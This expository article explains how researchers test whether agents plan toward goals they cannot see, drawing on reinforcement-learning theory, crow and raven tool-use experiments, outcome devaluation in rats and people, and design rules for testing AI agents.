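# Testing whether AI agents plan toward goals they cannot see when they act

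## What the tests must tell apart

Tests of planning toward unseen goals examine whether an animal, a person or an AI system chooses an action for the sake of an outcome it cannot perceive at the time. Psychologists ran related experiments on rats in mazes in the first half of the twentieth century, and AI researchers now test game-playing networks and language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots. All such tests are difficult to design because an agent can reach a goal in several steps without having planned any of them.

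Suppose a flat has two rooms. In the first room, a key and a biscuit are on a table, and the agent may take only one. In the second room, behind a closed door, is a locked box with a meal inside. The agent takes the key, walks to the second room, unlocks the box and eats the meal. Decision time is the moment when the agent reaches for the key and can use only its current input and whatever it has stored. At that moment, the meal is an unseen goal. Taking the key is an instrumental step, an action worth taking only because it makes a later step toward the goal possible.

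### Four ways to fetch a key

The agent may have planned. In that case, it knows that the key opens the box and that the box holds a meal, works out where each choice would lead, and takes the key because the meal is better than the biscuit. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a study of a game-playing agent's internals, sets three conditions for planning: the agent must form plans, evaluate their consequences, and use them to choose actions. An agent that represented the whole route to the box but took the key because it was shiny would not be planning, because the plan did not guide its choice.

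Another agent might take the key because doing so has led to reward before, and it has stored a high value for that action. Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, illustrate this with a driver who has learned that turning left at a certain junction is good, but knows nothing about the street that turn leads to. In the flat, the agent would know that taking the key is good, but would know nothing about locks.

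Repetition can also join the moves into a fixed sequence, such as taking the key, walking to the box, inserting the key and turning it. Morris and Cushman compare such sequences to tying a shoelace, where a person makes one decision and the separate movements follow from it. The whole sequence may have a value, and the agent may even have planned to start it, but the agent doesn't evaluate the individual moves. If somebody opened the box after the sequence began, the agent would still put the key in the lock and turn it.

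A language model, unlike a rat, may also take the key because of the text it was trained on. Characters in stories and games who find a key usually pick it up, so a model given a description of the first room may answer "take the key" whether or not there is a box. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) saw something similar in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They placed a language-model agent in a small grid world that contained a key but no door, and the agent still picked up the key in 17% of its runs. They conjecture that associations from training, such as the one between keys and progress in games, competed with the task in the prompt. In a grid where the agent did need the key, it succeeded every time. Planning could produce that result, but the association also favours picking up the key, so the result cannot show how much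 each contributed.

### Values worked out and values stored

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how agents learn from reward, has terms for stating these differences exactly. A *state* is the situation the agent is in, such as "in the first room" or "at the box with the key". An *action* takes the agent from one state to another. *Reward* is a number the agent receives after a step, and a *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, which gives a probability for each action in each state. *Habits and Goals in Synergy* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a goal, which is a state to reach, from reward, which is a number to maximise. In the flat, the goal is to be at the open box with the meal. Let the meal bring a reward of 10 and the biscuit a reward of 2.

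The *action value* Q(s, a) is the total reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and chooses well from then on. A *model-based* agent works this number out at decision time, from a learned model of what leads to what. The model has two parts: T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a, s′), the reward for that step. Morris and Cushman, who leave out any discount for delay, give the calculation in this form:

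Q(s, a) = sum over s′ of T(s, a, s′) × [R(s, a, s′) + highest Q(s′, a′)]

Here a′ runs over the actions available in s′. Each action in the flat leads to one state with certainty, so the sum has a single term (the walk between the rooms can count as part of taking the key). The calculation is easiest if we start with the last action. Opening the box brings 10 and ends the episode, so its value is 1 × (10 + 0) = 10. Taking the key brings nothing but leads to the box, so its value is 1 × (0 + 10) = 10. Taking the biscuit brings 2 and ends the episode, so its value is 2. The agent therefore takes the key, and it can do so on its first visit if it has already learned somewhere what the key opens and what the box contains.

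A *model-free* agent has no T and no R. It stores a value for each action in each state and corrects that value after each step. In the version known as Q-learning, the correction is:

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × [r + highest Q(s′, a′) − old Q(s, a)]

The reward just received is r, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how large a correction the agent makes. The term in brackets is the prediction error, which is the reward plus what the agent now expects from the next state, minus what it had expected before. Suppose α is 0.5, all values start at 0, and a trainer keeps the biscuit off the table for the first four trips.

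| After trip | Stored value of taking the key | Stored value of opening the box |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 6.875 | 9.375 |

On the first trip, the agent raises its value for opening the box from 0 to 5. Its value for taking the key doesn't change, because opening the box still had a value of 0 when the agent took the key. On the second trip, half of the box's 5 passes back to the key. By the end of the fourth trip, taking the key has a value of 6.875. The trainer then puts the biscuit back, and the agent takes the key because it has learned elsewhere that biscuits are worth only 2. A model-based agent would also take the key, but the model-free agent does so by comparing the two values, without looking ahead to the box or the meal.

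Each method has a drawback. A tree of possible futures grows quickly. With four moves to choose from at every step, ten steps give more than a million sequences. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) describes model-free control as replacing computation with memory. Model-free control therefore needs little computation at decision time, but the stored values depend on past rewards, and the agent can correct them only through fresh experience.

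### Goal-directed action and habit

Psychologists make a related distinction between goal-directed behaviour and habit. Dolan and Dayan call behaviour *goal-directed* if it reflects knowledge of how the action relates to its consequences and the outcome is desirable at the moment of choice. Heyes and Dickinson had proposed much the same two conditions, which *GOALIATH*, a theoretical paper on goal-directed behaviour, presents as a belief criterion and a desire criterion. The agent in the flat must know that the key leads to the meal and want the meal now. A *habit* is an action that a cue triggers because the agent has been rewarded for it, or has often repeated it, in the same situation, whatever the outcome is now worth.

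Experimenters cannot observe knowledge or desire directly, so they need a definition of goal-directed action that they can test. *Hierarchical Action Control*, a paper on how actions and habits work together, defines an action as goal-directed if it is sensitive both to changes in its causal relation to its consequences and to changes in the value of those consequences. The paper also warns that demonstrating a habit is not straightforward. In the flat, for example, an agent that keeps fetching the key after the meal has spoiled may be acting from habit, but it may also have missed the change, forgotten it, or failed to work out what it implies for the key.

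Many researchers equate habit with model-free choice and goal-directed action with model-based choice. This match is useful but loose. For example, the welded sequence of moves is habitual in the ordinary sense but involves no stored value for the separate moves. Morris and Cushman adopt the match, but they acknowledge that others dispute it and that there may be a spectrum between the two kinds of algorithm.

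When applied to a trained network, "model-free" often means only that engineers gave it no model of its world and built no search procedure into it. The term doesn't establish how the finished network chooses its actions. *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) examines whether an agent can count as planning if it has no explicit model of its environment and runs no explicit simulation, and reports that such an agent can learn many of the behavioural characteristics of planning. We therefore can't settle the question about the key from how the network was trained.

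### When the goal is out of view

In the first room the agent acts under *partial observability*, meaning that its input shows only part of the state of its world. The room looks the same whether the box next door is full or empty, so an agent whose policy depended only on current input would have to treat both cases alike. To do better, it must also use other information, such as a memory of what it saw or an estimate of what is likely. If it gives probability p to the box being full, the key is worth 10 × p, which is more than the biscuit whenever p is above 0.2.

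Some researchers deliberately build this condition into their test worlds. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2025) study agents that can observe only part of ForageWorld, a simulated arena with predators and with food patches that run out. Arghal and colleagues instead showed their agent the whole grid, partly to remove memory, uncertain perception and the need to explore as confounding factors.

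A goal can be out of view for different reasons, which require different abilities from the agent. The agent may have seen the goal earlier, for example if someone put a meal in the box while the agent watched, then led it to the first room. The agent then has to remember the meal through a delay and assume that it is still there, which takes little further inference.

Somebody may also have described the goal to the agent without ever showing it. For example, the agent might read a note saying that the box next door holds a meal and that the key on the table opens it. The agent has never dealt with this box, so it has no stored value from past experience with it. It has to turn the words into a state that it could reach and connect that state with the key. A person may have to remember a note they read an hour ago, whereas a language model usually still has the description in its prompt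 when it chooses. To test the model's memory as well, a researcher would have to remove the description before the model chooses.

The agent may also not have discovered the goal yet. Nobody has told it where the box is, or that there is one. If it takes the key, it is guessing that there is a lock somewhere in the flat. It has to search, remember where it has already looked, and judge when further searching is unlikely to be worth the effort. This case probably requires the most inference, and failures are hard to interpret because an agent that never finds the box may plan well but explore badly.

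A goal can be something the agent has not yet produced. For example, a language model might write a couplet about the flat, ending the first line with "locks" and the second with "box". The word "box" is not part of the couplet until the model writes it, so planning the rhyme does not depend on remembering an earlier scene. If the model settled on "box" before starting the second line, that choice must persist in its internal activity or be made again at each word, and it must shape the words that lead up to the rhyme. Arghal and colleagues cite several studies in which language models selected later output before generating the words in between. An observer who has only the finished couplet cannot tell when the model chose the rhyme.

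### Why hiding the goal is not enough

Hiding the goal rules out one explanation, stimulus-bound behaviour toward the goal itself, in which an agent heads for food because it perceives food. But the key is still visible, and the 6.875 is assigned to taking it. The agent looks up that number without reference to the box, so a wall in front of the box doesn't change it. Seeing the key is also enough to start the welded sequence, and the word "key" is enough for a language model that repeats what texts say about keys.

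Even if a test also requires memory, an agent can pass it without planning. The agent can store values for situations that include what it remembers, with a high value for taking the key after seeing the box filled and a low one after seeing it emptied. Given enough practice with both, it would take the key only after seeing the box filled.

Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, used simulations to test how much stored values can achieve. His simulated animals learned a value for each response to an object and a value for the object itself, which grew because food kept following it (conditioned reinforcement). They could not simulate outcomes, yet they came to prefer objects that would bring food later. When he removed the object values, they no longer learned this preference, since picking up the right object never brought food immediately. The Q-learning rule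 shows why, because without the term "highest Q(s′, a′)", the value of taking the key stays at 0 however many trips the agent makes. *Great apes can defer exchange*, a report on apes that traded objects for food after a delay, concedes that its subjects may have selected the right object because training had reinforced it so heavily.

Experimenters therefore combine hiding with other controls. They can change the value of the goal after training. If the meal becomes worthless, the worked-out value of the key drops from 10 to 0 as soon as the agent knows, while the stored value stays at 6.875. They can change the route, for instance by letting the agent find out, away from the first room, that the box now opens with a coin. They can require the agent to combine steps it has learned only separately, although with a language model it is hard to be sure that the combination appeared nowhere in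 the training text. They can withhold feedback by ending each test trial once the agent has picked something up. Otherwise, an agent that kept tasting the worthless meal would, at the learning rate used above, come to prefer the biscuit after five more trips without planning. With an artificial network, they can also train a probe, a small model that reads a variable such as the goal's location from the network's activity, and then intervene on that activity to see whether the behaviour changes as predicted.

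## Crows and tools kept out of sight

New Caledonian crows use sticks as tools in the wild, and in captivity they can use one tool to get another. In *Cognitive Processes Associated with Sequential Tool Use in New Caledonian Crows* (2009), Wimpenny, Weir and colleagues gave seven captive crows tasks that required up to three tools in sequence. They pointed out that a range of mental processes could produce such behaviour. In these early studies the crows could see every part of the problem at once. A crow could therefore have worked one step at a time, using the tool in its beak on whatever was within reach and then using whatever came out, without thinking about the food when it started.

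In *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*, Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues (2019) set up the task so that the crows could not see one stage from another. The crows faced much the same problem as the agent in the flat, because they had to decide where to take a tool while the next tool and the food were both out of sight.

### Using one tool to get another

Gruber and colleagues built two kinds of apparatus, each worked by only one tool. One was a horizontal tube holding an object that a crow could lever out with a stick. The other was a clear box holding an object on a platform that collapsed when a crow dropped a stone down a chute. A bend in the chute kept sticks from reaching the platform. The apparatuses stood around a wooden screen with a large compartment on each of three sides and a small one on the fourth. A crow could look into only one compartment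 at a time.

The crows had already learned that sticks work in tubes and stones in boxes, and they then practised choosing a tool for an apparatus they could not see. They made an average of 8 errors before passing when the stick and the stone were together in one compartment and the apparatus was in another, and 30.7 when the two tools were in separate compartments. Gruber and colleagues think the crows would probably have failed the main experiment without this practice. No crow had used one tool to get another before the experiment began.

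In a typical trial, the crow saw that the small compartment was empty and had a minute to inspect the three large ones. One held a stone in a tube, another a long stick in a tube, and the third a platform box containing meat. The experimenter then put a short stick in the small compartment. The crow had to use the short stick to get the stone, then carry the stone to the box and use it to release the meat. The long stick was a distractor, familiar and easy to extract but useless for this box. In the reverse version, the crow started with a stone and had to use it to release a long stick, leave another stone alone, and use the stick to pull meat out of a tube.

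The experimenter stopped the trial if the crow took its starting tool to the distractor, took it straight to the meat, or fetched the right tool and then put it into the distractor. To pass, a crow needed 16 correct trials out of 20. A crow that chose at random between the two hidden tools would pass in fewer than 1% of 20-trial blocks.

The screen kept the sight of the stone from drawing the crow toward it. Because there was a distractor and the researchers randomized the positions, a crow that pushed its stick into the first tube it reached, or always went to the same side, would be right only half the time. The six crows tested in 2017 could still carry a tool to an apparatus, look inside and move on without penalty, so they could delay the decision until they saw the contents. Gruber and colleagues reanalyzed the results of that year's successful crows, excluding all trials in which this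 had happened. One crow, Aretha, was right in 12 of her remaining 14 trials, and another, Freddie, in 14 of 18. For the eight crows tested in 2018, the researchers counted any such look as an error. Under that rule, a crow named Saturn was right 20 times out of 20, and another, Triton, 16 times.

A crow could also have learned to fetch another tool every time, whatever the food required. To rule this out, the researchers mixed in "shortcut" trials, in which the crow started with a stone, the meat lay in a platform box, and both other apparatuses held sticks. The crow had to ignore the sticks and take the stone to the meat. In the last experiment, a tube and a box each held the same kind of tool, and the crow had to choose the one that its starting tool could open.

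| Task | Crows tested | Crows that passed | Trials they needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start with stick, fetch stone | 14 | 11 | up to 43 |
| Start with stone, fetch stick | 14 | 4 | up to 46 |
| Both of these mixed with shortcuts | 8 | 4 | 25, 26, 39 and 69 |
| Choose the apparatus, starting with stick | 3 | 3 | within 20 |
| Choose the apparatus, starting with stone | 3 | 1 | within 60 |

Most of these passes are weak evidence for planning. The crows got meat for each correct choice, so a crow that passed after 40 trials had many chances to learn the answer during the test. Four of the eleven crows that began with the stick task passed with five errors or fewer, which is much harder to explain by learning during the test. One crow, Saturn, made no errors but failed when the researchers mixed the tasks.

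The crows' trouble with stones is odd under any explanation of their behavior. Gruber and colleagues suggest that carrying a stone took more of a crow's attention, or that crows find it harder to start a plan with a stone because they use sticks in the wild but not stones.

### Choosing a tool for the apparatus next door

*Dimensions of corvid consciousness*, a review of research on the crow family, describes a related design called the *spoon test*, in which an animal that has seen an apparatus must later collect a suitable tool from a separate place and keep it for possible use. Apes and birds have passed versions of this test, but usually only one of the objects on offer had ever been useful, so an animal could have picked it because it had come to like it. A 2018 study of young children gave some support to this concern. The children saw a problem and then chose between two objects they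 valued highly, only one of which solved it. Those under five chose at chance, although they remembered the problem.

Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020) responded in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* with a test in which every tool was right on some occasions and wrong on others. The team included scientists from both sides of the dispute and registered its plan in advance. It taught crows three pairings: a stick for a tube, a stone for a platform box, and a hook for a machine that dispensed food when the crow dropped the hook into a slot. Three of the nine crows failed to learn the pairings.

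The other six then learned a routine. A crow looked at a baited apparatus for one minute and moved to the room next door. Five minutes later it could take one of five objects: a stick, a stone, a hook, a ball or a small piece of apple. After ten more minutes the door opened and the crow could carry its object back to the apparatus. During this training the apparatus was always the tube. On some trials the tube held meat, which crows prefer to apple, and the right choice was the stick. On others the tube held apple and a piece of meat lay among the five objects, so the right choice was the meat. Four crows learned to do both after 20 to 25 trials.

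In the test, the crows saw the platform box on five trials and the dispenser on five. They had never gone through the routine with either one, and the stick, which had worked in the routine so far, was now always wrong. A crow choosing at random among the five objects would average two correct choices in ten. Neptune scored 9, Triton and Uranus scored 7 each, and Saturn scored 3. Boeckle and colleagues argue that the first three crows were changing their choice with the apparatus, because a crow that always chose the same tool could score at most 5.

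No crow chose the apple or the ball, possibly because the crows had learned in training to ignore them. Boeckle and colleagues repeated the analysis as if there had been only three objects, and the same three crows still beat chance. A stricter comparison is with a crow that has stopped taking the stick and picks at random between the stone and the hook. Such a crow would score 7 or more out of 10 about 17% of the time, but 9 or more only 1% of the time. Together, the four crows were right in 26 of 40 trials. Guessing this way would do at least as well about 4% of the time. The platform box and the dispenser also alternated, so a crow could do well by switching tools after each success, without remembering what it had seen. A random order would have ruled out this strategy.

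### How stored values can look like planning

The idea that animals pass such tests through associative learning alone was stated most sharply in a dispute about ravens. In *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, Kabadayi and Osvath (2017) taught ravens to open an apparatus with a stone and to trade a bottle cap to a human for food. Later, with neither the apparatus nor the human in view, each raven chose from a tray that held the useful object and three useless ones, then had to wait 15 minutes before it could use its choice. Five ravens took part, four in each task, and they chose the useful object in all eight first trials. They took the bottle cap in 143 of 144 choices. When the wait was 17 hours, they still chose and used the right object in about nine trials out of ten.

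Kabadayi and Osvath argue that success on the first trial rules out habit. They also tested whether the ravens valued the objects in their own right. When the tray also held a piece of food, the ravens chose the stone or token in about 73% of trials if they had to wait 15 minutes to use it, and in 100% if they could use it at once. They reason that an object with a fixed value of its own should be equally attractive in both cases.

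Redshaw, Taylor and Suddendorf criticised the raven study in 2017, and Lind counts them among those who put its results down to associative learning. Hampton (2019), in *Parallel overinterpretation of behavior of apes and corvids*, also denies that the study demonstrates planning. Lind's simulations turned this criticism into a mechanism with numbers. His learner's value for making response B to stimulus S is v(S→B), and its value for the stimulus itself, which provides the conditioned reinforcement, is w(S). When response B to stimulus S leads to a new stimulus S′, the learner makes two corrections:

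change in v(S→B) = α × [u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S→B)]

change in w(S) = α × [u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S)]

Here u is the inborn value of a stimulus, which is 6 for the preferred food and 0 for a stone. Lind set the learning rate α to 0.2 and started every v at 1. In the raven task, the learner sees the stone, takes it, meets the apparatus, uses the stone and gets the food. The table shows how these values change with practice. It omits a small penalty that Lind attached to each response.

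| After practice trial | w(apparatus) | w(stone) | v(take stone) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 2.16 | 0.24 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 2.93 | 0.62 | 1.14 |
| 8 | 4.99 | 2.98 | 3.15 |

On the first trial, taking the stone leads only to an apparatus with no value yet, so v(take stone) falls from 1 to 0.8. The food then gives the apparatus a value of 1.2. From the next trial on, seeing the apparatus rewards taking the stone, and the stone begins to gain value too. Lind assumed that the ravens also handled each useless object five times without reward, which lowers the value of taking one from 1 to 0.33.

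The learner then gives each option a weight of e to the power v and picks in proportion to the weights. After eight practice trials, which Lind takes as the minimum for the stone, taking the stone has a weight of 23.3 and taking each useless object has a weight of 1.4, so the learner picks the stone about 85% of the time on the first test trial. The ravens had 35 practice trials with the token, and after that many the learner picks it about 99% of the time. If we delete w from the equations, v(take stone) falls to 0.17 and the learner picks the stone 22% of the time, slightly less often than by chance.

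This learner should therefore choose correctly on the first trial, because it acquired its preference before the test. It should also succeed after the long delay, because the values are stored in long-term memory and a trained raven doesn't forget overnight how to trade a token. To explain the rise from 73% to 100%, Lind points out that without the wait the ravens could get food after every correct choice, whereas with the wait they got it only every second time they had the object in front of them. His simulated ravens improved in the same way.

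Lind used the same learner to simulate a 2006 study by Mulcahy and Call, in which orangutans and bonobos chose a tool, left the room and came back an hour or a night later. As with the real animals, the simulated apes did worse than the simulated ravens, because the apes had less practice and no unrewarded experience with the useless objects. But the simulated success rate was too low for ravens using the stone, and too high for apes in a final experiment where they only had to bring the tool back, without using it, to get the reward. Two real apes did this in only 2 of 16 trials. Mulcahy and Call took that failure as a sign that planning, not conditioning, explained the apes' earlier success. Lind answers that the link between tool and reward was unclear in this experiment, which would slow associative learning too.

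Lind chose his settings by hand, so his fit shows that a learner of this kind could produce the results. He claims only that nobody can rule it out. He and his colleagues had published the learner two years earlier, so he did not invent it for this purpose. Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist (2020) later developed its two equations into a general theory of animal learning in *A-learning*.

*Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly* (Osvath and Kabadayi, 2018), a reply to critics, defines flexible planning as making decisions about futures beyond what one can currently sense, in areas where one has no natural predisposition. Lind's learner meets this definition, as Lind notes, although it cannot imagine an outcome. The disagreement over ravens is therefore partly about what "planning" means. If it means working out consequences at decision time, as in the example of the flat, the raven results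 do not settle whether ravens plan.

### What the learner can and cannot do with the crow tasks

Conditioned reinforcement explains well why a crow works to get a stone it can't eat out of a tube. Stones have led to meat, so they have become rewarding. But the stick has become rewarding too, which is a problem for Lind's learner. When Gruber's crow stood at the small compartment with a short stick in its beak, the view was the same whether the stone was to the left or to the right. A learner that responds only to what it perceives would give "go left" the same value in both cases and be right half the time. Likewise, Boeckle's five objects looked the same whichever apparatus stood next door, so the learner would favour one tool throughout, probably the stick, and would score 5 at best.

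To match the better crows, the learner needs to remember what it saw, and it can treat that memory as one more stimulus. This modest addition could account for most of the results. In Boeckle's test, the crows had learned to use stones with the platform box, so remembering the box might trigger the same response as seeing it. The crow would then take the stone because it remembered the box, without working out that it would see the box again in ten minutes. Boeckle and colleagues think an associative explanation is unlikely, given the delays and the new combinations, but they concede that they cannot completely rule it out. They propose a control in which the crow watches somebody remove or destroy the apparatus before it chooses. A crow that expects to use the stone should now take the apple, while a crow that merely responds to the memory of the box should still take the stone.

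Gruber's tasks have similar weak points. In the first experiment, the right tool to fetch was always the one the crow was not holding. A crow that followed this rule would pass with either starting tool, without thinking of the meat. The rule fails on shortcut trials because it sends the crow after a stick. But the crows had often got meat by dropping a stone into a baited box, and had never got meat directly by releasing a stick, so stored values also favour the shortcut. A crow could pass the last experiment by knowing only that sticks go into tubes and stones into boxes. These explanations all assume that the crow remembered what each compartment held, which is the study's best-supported finding. They are less able to explain why some crows made few errors from the start, before the test had taught them any rule about fetching tools. They also predict that the crows would do as well with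 stones as with sticks in the last experiment, but the crows did worse with stones.

A version with a third kind of starting tool would be more informative. Suppose the crow started with a hook that could release either the stone or the stick, and the meat was sometimes in a tube and sometimes in a box. The right tool to fetch would then depend only on where the hidden meat was, and the crow could not work it out from the hook or the apparatus that held the tool.

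Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, call Gruber's result conclusive evidence that birds can mentally represent tool problems, but list the raven study as still in dispute. Taylor was an author of the crow study, so this judgment is not independent, but ranking the crow study higher is fair because the crow designs set one valued tool against another. De Mahy, Esteve and Santariello (2021) commented on Boeckle's test in "New test, old problems", and Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2021) replied in *New Caledonian crows' planning behaviour*. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*, a review of animal memory, finds "abundant disagreements" about how to read experiments on planning in animals.

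### Rules for testing an AI system

An AI test can hide the next tool and the goal, as the screen did for the crows. When the agent chooses, its input should show only the first tool, and it should not be able to look again before it commits to a choice. In a simulated room, this requires a wall that blocks the agent's view. With a language model, the researcher has to delete the description of the next room from the prompt.

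The test also needs a useless but attractive alternative, and the researcher has to check that it is attractive. Kabadayi and Osvath checked this for the food on their tray. The ravens took it in every trial when no tool or token was available, so indifference to the food is unlikely to explain why they later declined it. There was no similar evidence that Boeckle's ball and apple were attractive. For a language-model agent, a key that opens nothing may work, since such agents sometimes pick one up anyway.

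Each tool should earn the same reward equally often during training, so that the agent learns to value the tools equally. In the test, each tool should be correct in half of the trials, in random order and regardless of the starting tool. Researchers can count the rewards exactly if they train an agent from scratch. They can't do this for a language model, whose training text includes many mentions of keys and doors, but they can invent objects with made-up names and explain in the prompt what each one does.

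Finally, the researcher should score the agent's first choice in its first trial, before any feedback. This rules out learning during the test but not before it, as Lind's 85% shows, so the score is informative only if the agent had not already learned to prefer one of the tools. The score also provides little evidence about an individual animal, because a crow has only one first trial and an even chance of picking the right one of two tools by luck. The researcher can reset an artificial agent to its state before the test as often as needed, and can give it a hundred different layouts, each for the first time.

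## Changing what an outcome is worth, or how it is reached, after training

The crow experiments were hard to interpret because stored values and planning often led to the same choice of tool. Researchers can instead set up a test in which the two lead to different actions. They teach an animal to earn food, make the food worthless, and then see whether the animal still works for it. Psychologists call this procedure *outcome devaluation*, and Adams and Dickinson developed it in experiments on rats in the early 1980s. Later researchers also changed the route to the reward, because an agent can adjust to a new value without planning.

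### Working for food that has become worthless

*Model based control can give rise to devaluation insensitive choice* (Garrett, Allan and Daw, 2023) describes a typical devaluation experiment. A rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then removes the lever, gives the rat pellets and makes it ill, for example by injecting lithium chloride, so that it comes to dislike the pellets. Finally, the experimenter returns the lever and counts how often the rat presses it, although pressing it no longer delivers pellets.

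The lever has to be absent while the rat learns to dislike the food. If the rat pressed, ate and fell ill, it would learn directly that pressing is bad, and its stored value for pressing would fall. The pellets have to be absent during the test because a rat that tasted a disgusting pellet after each press would gradually stop pressing without planning, like the agent that kept tasting the worthless meal. With both precautions, the illness can reduce pressing only if the rat combines two things it learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are bad.

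The experimenter also needs two checks. A control group gets the same pellets and injections, but at separate times, so these rats don't connect the illness with the food. If they also press less, the illness itself is the cause. After the lever test, the experimenter offers the rats free pellets. If a rat eats them, the injections didn't put it off the food, so its pressing can't show whether it acts from habit.

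Rats tested without food eventually stop pressing the lever, whether or not they still want the food. Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues, in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*, point out that the gap between pressing for good food and pressing for spoiled food is often largest early in the test. A researcher who analyses a longer stretch is therefore more likely to find no difference and conclude that the rats were acting from habit. Experimenters also have to reward only some of the presses during training, because otherwise the rats would stop pressing in the test before anyone could measure much. This makes the method poorly suited to actions that have been rewarded every time.

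After moderate training, rats press a lever less often for food that has made them ill, which is the standard sign of goal-directed action. Rats with far more training often keep pressing for pellets they refuse to eat. Researchers usually take this as a sign of habit, but it appears only under particular conditions. Watson and colleagues note that habits develop faster when food becomes available after a certain time than when it depends on the number of presses. Habits do not develop when rats learn two responses that earn two different foods.

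The effect of long training has been hard to find in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (De Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to produce habits in the laboratory. Four other laboratories then ran a joint preregistered experiment and found no statistical evidence that the amount of training affected habits.

These failures don't show that people have no habits. People who notice that the test differs from the training may start thinking about what they are doing, and a few laboratory sessions are little practice compared with years of driving the same way to work. Averages can also hide differences between individuals. Watson and colleagues describe an experiment in which about a third of the participants worked less for a devalued food, while the rest worked about equally hard for both foods. The group still showed a significant difference,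 so the usual analysis would have classed all of them as goal-directed.

### Passing the test without planning

A rat that stops pressing the lever has used what it knows about the food, but it may not have worked through the steps from lever to food at the time. An agent can use less computation by storing, for each state, a prediction of which states will follow, separately from what those states are worth.

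This stored prediction is the *successor representation*. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, define it as a table M. The entry M(s, s′) is the number of visits the agent expects to make to state s′ after starting in state s and following its current policy, with later visits counting for less. The agent also stores R(s′), the reward in each state. *Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays* gives the rule for combining them:

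V(s) = sum over s′ of M(s, s′) × R(s′)

V(s) is the value of being in state s. In the flat, let s be holding the key. From there, the agent expects to reach the meal once, so the entry for the meal in M is 1 and the value is 1 × 10 = 10, if we ignore discounting for delay. When the agent learns that the meal has spoiled, R for the meal drops to 0, and the value of holding the key immediately becomes 1 × 0 = 0. The agent therefore passes the devaluation test without considering the walk, the lock or the box. It may have lost track of these steps, since M records only where the agent tends to end up.

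An agent can learn M by the same kind of small corrections that a model-free agent makes to its action values. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* therefore suggests that choices that look model-based may come from processes much like model-free learning. Neither outcome devaluation nor the two-step task, a choice test widely used with people, can distinguish these processes from model-based ones.

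The method handles changes in the route to an outcome poorly. If the box now opens with a coin instead of the key, the table still predicts that taking the key leads to the meal. The agent corrects that entry only after it has taken the key and found that the box stays shut.

An experiment with people made use of this weakness. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes the design. Each participant first saw two sequences of three pictures, each followed by a reward. Call the first sequence A, B, C and let it end in 10 dollars, and call the second D, E, F and let it end in 1 dollar. In the next phase the participant saw only the last two pictures of each sequence, with one of two changes:

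- In a *reward change*, B still led to C and E to F, but C now paid 1 dollar and F paid 10.
- In a *transition change*, C still paid 10 dollars and F still paid 1, but B now led to F and E led to C.

The participant then said which of the two starting pictures, A or D, was better. Neither had appeared since the first phase. D was now the better choice after both changes, because it led to 10 dollars and A led to 1.

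After the first phase, an agent with a successor representation expects to reach C once from A and F once from D. A is worth 1 × 10 + 0 × 1 = 10, and D is worth 0 × 10 + 1 × 1 = 1. If the rewards change, the agent uses the new rewards in the same sums. A is then worth 1 × 1 + 0 × 10 = 1 and D is worth 0 × 1 + 1 × 10 = 10, so the agent switches to D. If the transitions change instead, the rewards stay the same, and the agent corrects its predictions for B and E, which it has just seen, but not for A and D. It therefore still values A at 10 and wrongly chooses it.

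| Agent | Values of A and D after reward change | Values of A and D after transition change |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free | 10 and 1 (wrong) | 10 and 1 (wrong) |
| Successor representation | 1 and 10 (right) | 10 and 1 (wrong) |
| Model-based | 1 and 10 (right) | 1 and 10 (right) |

The model-free agent fails both times because it stores only a value for each starting picture and has had no chance to correct those values. After the transition change, the model-based agent finds that A leads to B, B now leads to F, and F pays 1 dollar.

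The results for 58 people did not match any row of the table exactly. Their preferences moved toward the better starting picture after both kinds of change, but further after a reward change. People took longer to answer after a transition change. A mixture of the successor representation and model-based choice fitted the results best.

A second experiment addressed the possibility that people simply find new connections harder to learn than new amounts of money. Participants chose their own way through the rooms of a castle, and in one condition only a reward changed, but in a way that should still mislead a successor representation. Suppose a room on the left has exits to $5 and $2, and the best exit on the right leads to $8. A participant learns to go right, and to take the $5 exit whenever they are on the left. The experimenter then raises the $2 to $20. Going left is now best, but the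 participant's stored prediction is still that going left leads to the $5 room, so the left seems worth $5. People switched less often after this kind of change than after an ordinary reward change, and about as often as after a transition change. This is good evidence that people store predictions about where they will end up, because in this condition they had no new connection to learn.

An agent that passes a transition-change test may still not have planned at decision time. Between the phases, it could have replayed its memories, following A to B and then B to F, and corrected its prediction for A. It would still have worked out a consequence it had never experienced, but during the test it would only have had to look up the answer. Testing immediately after the change leaves less time for such replay.

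### Failing the test without a habit

An agent that plans can also keep pressing the lever. Garrett and colleagues showed this with a simulated agent that stored no action values and instead worked out the consequences of each choice from learned models. It sorted its experiences into situations, learned a separate model for each, and used the available cues to judge which one applied. Similarly, a person who falls ill after eating prawns at one restaurant may still order them at another, and could explain why.

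The simulated agent had 30 trials with the lever, then 15 trials in which pellets led to illness and 15 harmless trials without pellets, and then a lever test. When the illness occurred in the room with the lever, the agent pressed much less than simulated controls. When it occurred in a different room, the agent pressed about as much as the controls. In that case, its model for the lever room still predicted that a pellet would be pleasant, so pressing made sense. The location of the illness affects real rats in the same way.

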